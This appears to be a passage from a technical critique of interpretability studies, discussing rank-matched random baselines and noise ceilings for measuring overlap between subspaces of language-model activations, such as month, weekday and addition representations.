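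The overlap expected by chance depends on the ranks of both subspaces. In a 4,096-dimensional space, two random nine-dimensional subspaces have a mean cosine of 0.04, but a nine-dimensional and a 199-dimensional one have about 0.22. Kumar and colleagues account for this by drawing random pairs with the same ranks as the actual pair. *Arithmetic in the Wild* uses rank 16 for its random baseline throughout, although months and weekdays have rank eight. The correct baseline for two rank-eight subspaces is 0.04 instead of 0.05, a difference that doesn't matter in practice at these sizes.

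Differences in rank could matter more for the dense latents. The number of these latents varies by layer and grows in the last two, and a larger subspace tends to have smaller angles with other subspaces. The large angles between the last layers and the earlier ones are therefore unlikely to be a side effect of rank, which would have made them smaller.

A high score is also harder to interpret when the subspaces differ in rank. An eight-dimensional subspace inside a 16-dimensional one has a mean cosine of 1, so the subspace for months could be only part of the addition subspace and still score as identical to it.

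None of the four studies reports the overlap between two estimates of the same subspace, so there is no upper reference point for judging low and middling values. Suppose a method recovers a 16-dimensional subspace imperfectly, and half of the squared length of each estimated direction is noise. Each estimate is then tilted 45° from the true subspace, and two independent estimates are about 60° apart in every dimension, with a mean cosine of 0.5 and a projector overlap of 0.25. These estimates describe the same subspace, but their projector overlap is the same as that of two subspaces that share four directions and are unrelated in the other 12.

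The check would take little extra work in each case: a second DAS run from a different start, a second autoencoder at the same layer, or splitting the 948 situations or the arithmetic problems in half. For learned dictionaries, the ceiling on measurable overlap can be low. On Pythia-6.9B, the overlap between different random starts was 0.274. If the dense latents were that unreliable, an overlap of 0.2 between two layers would be most of the overlap that any comparison could show.
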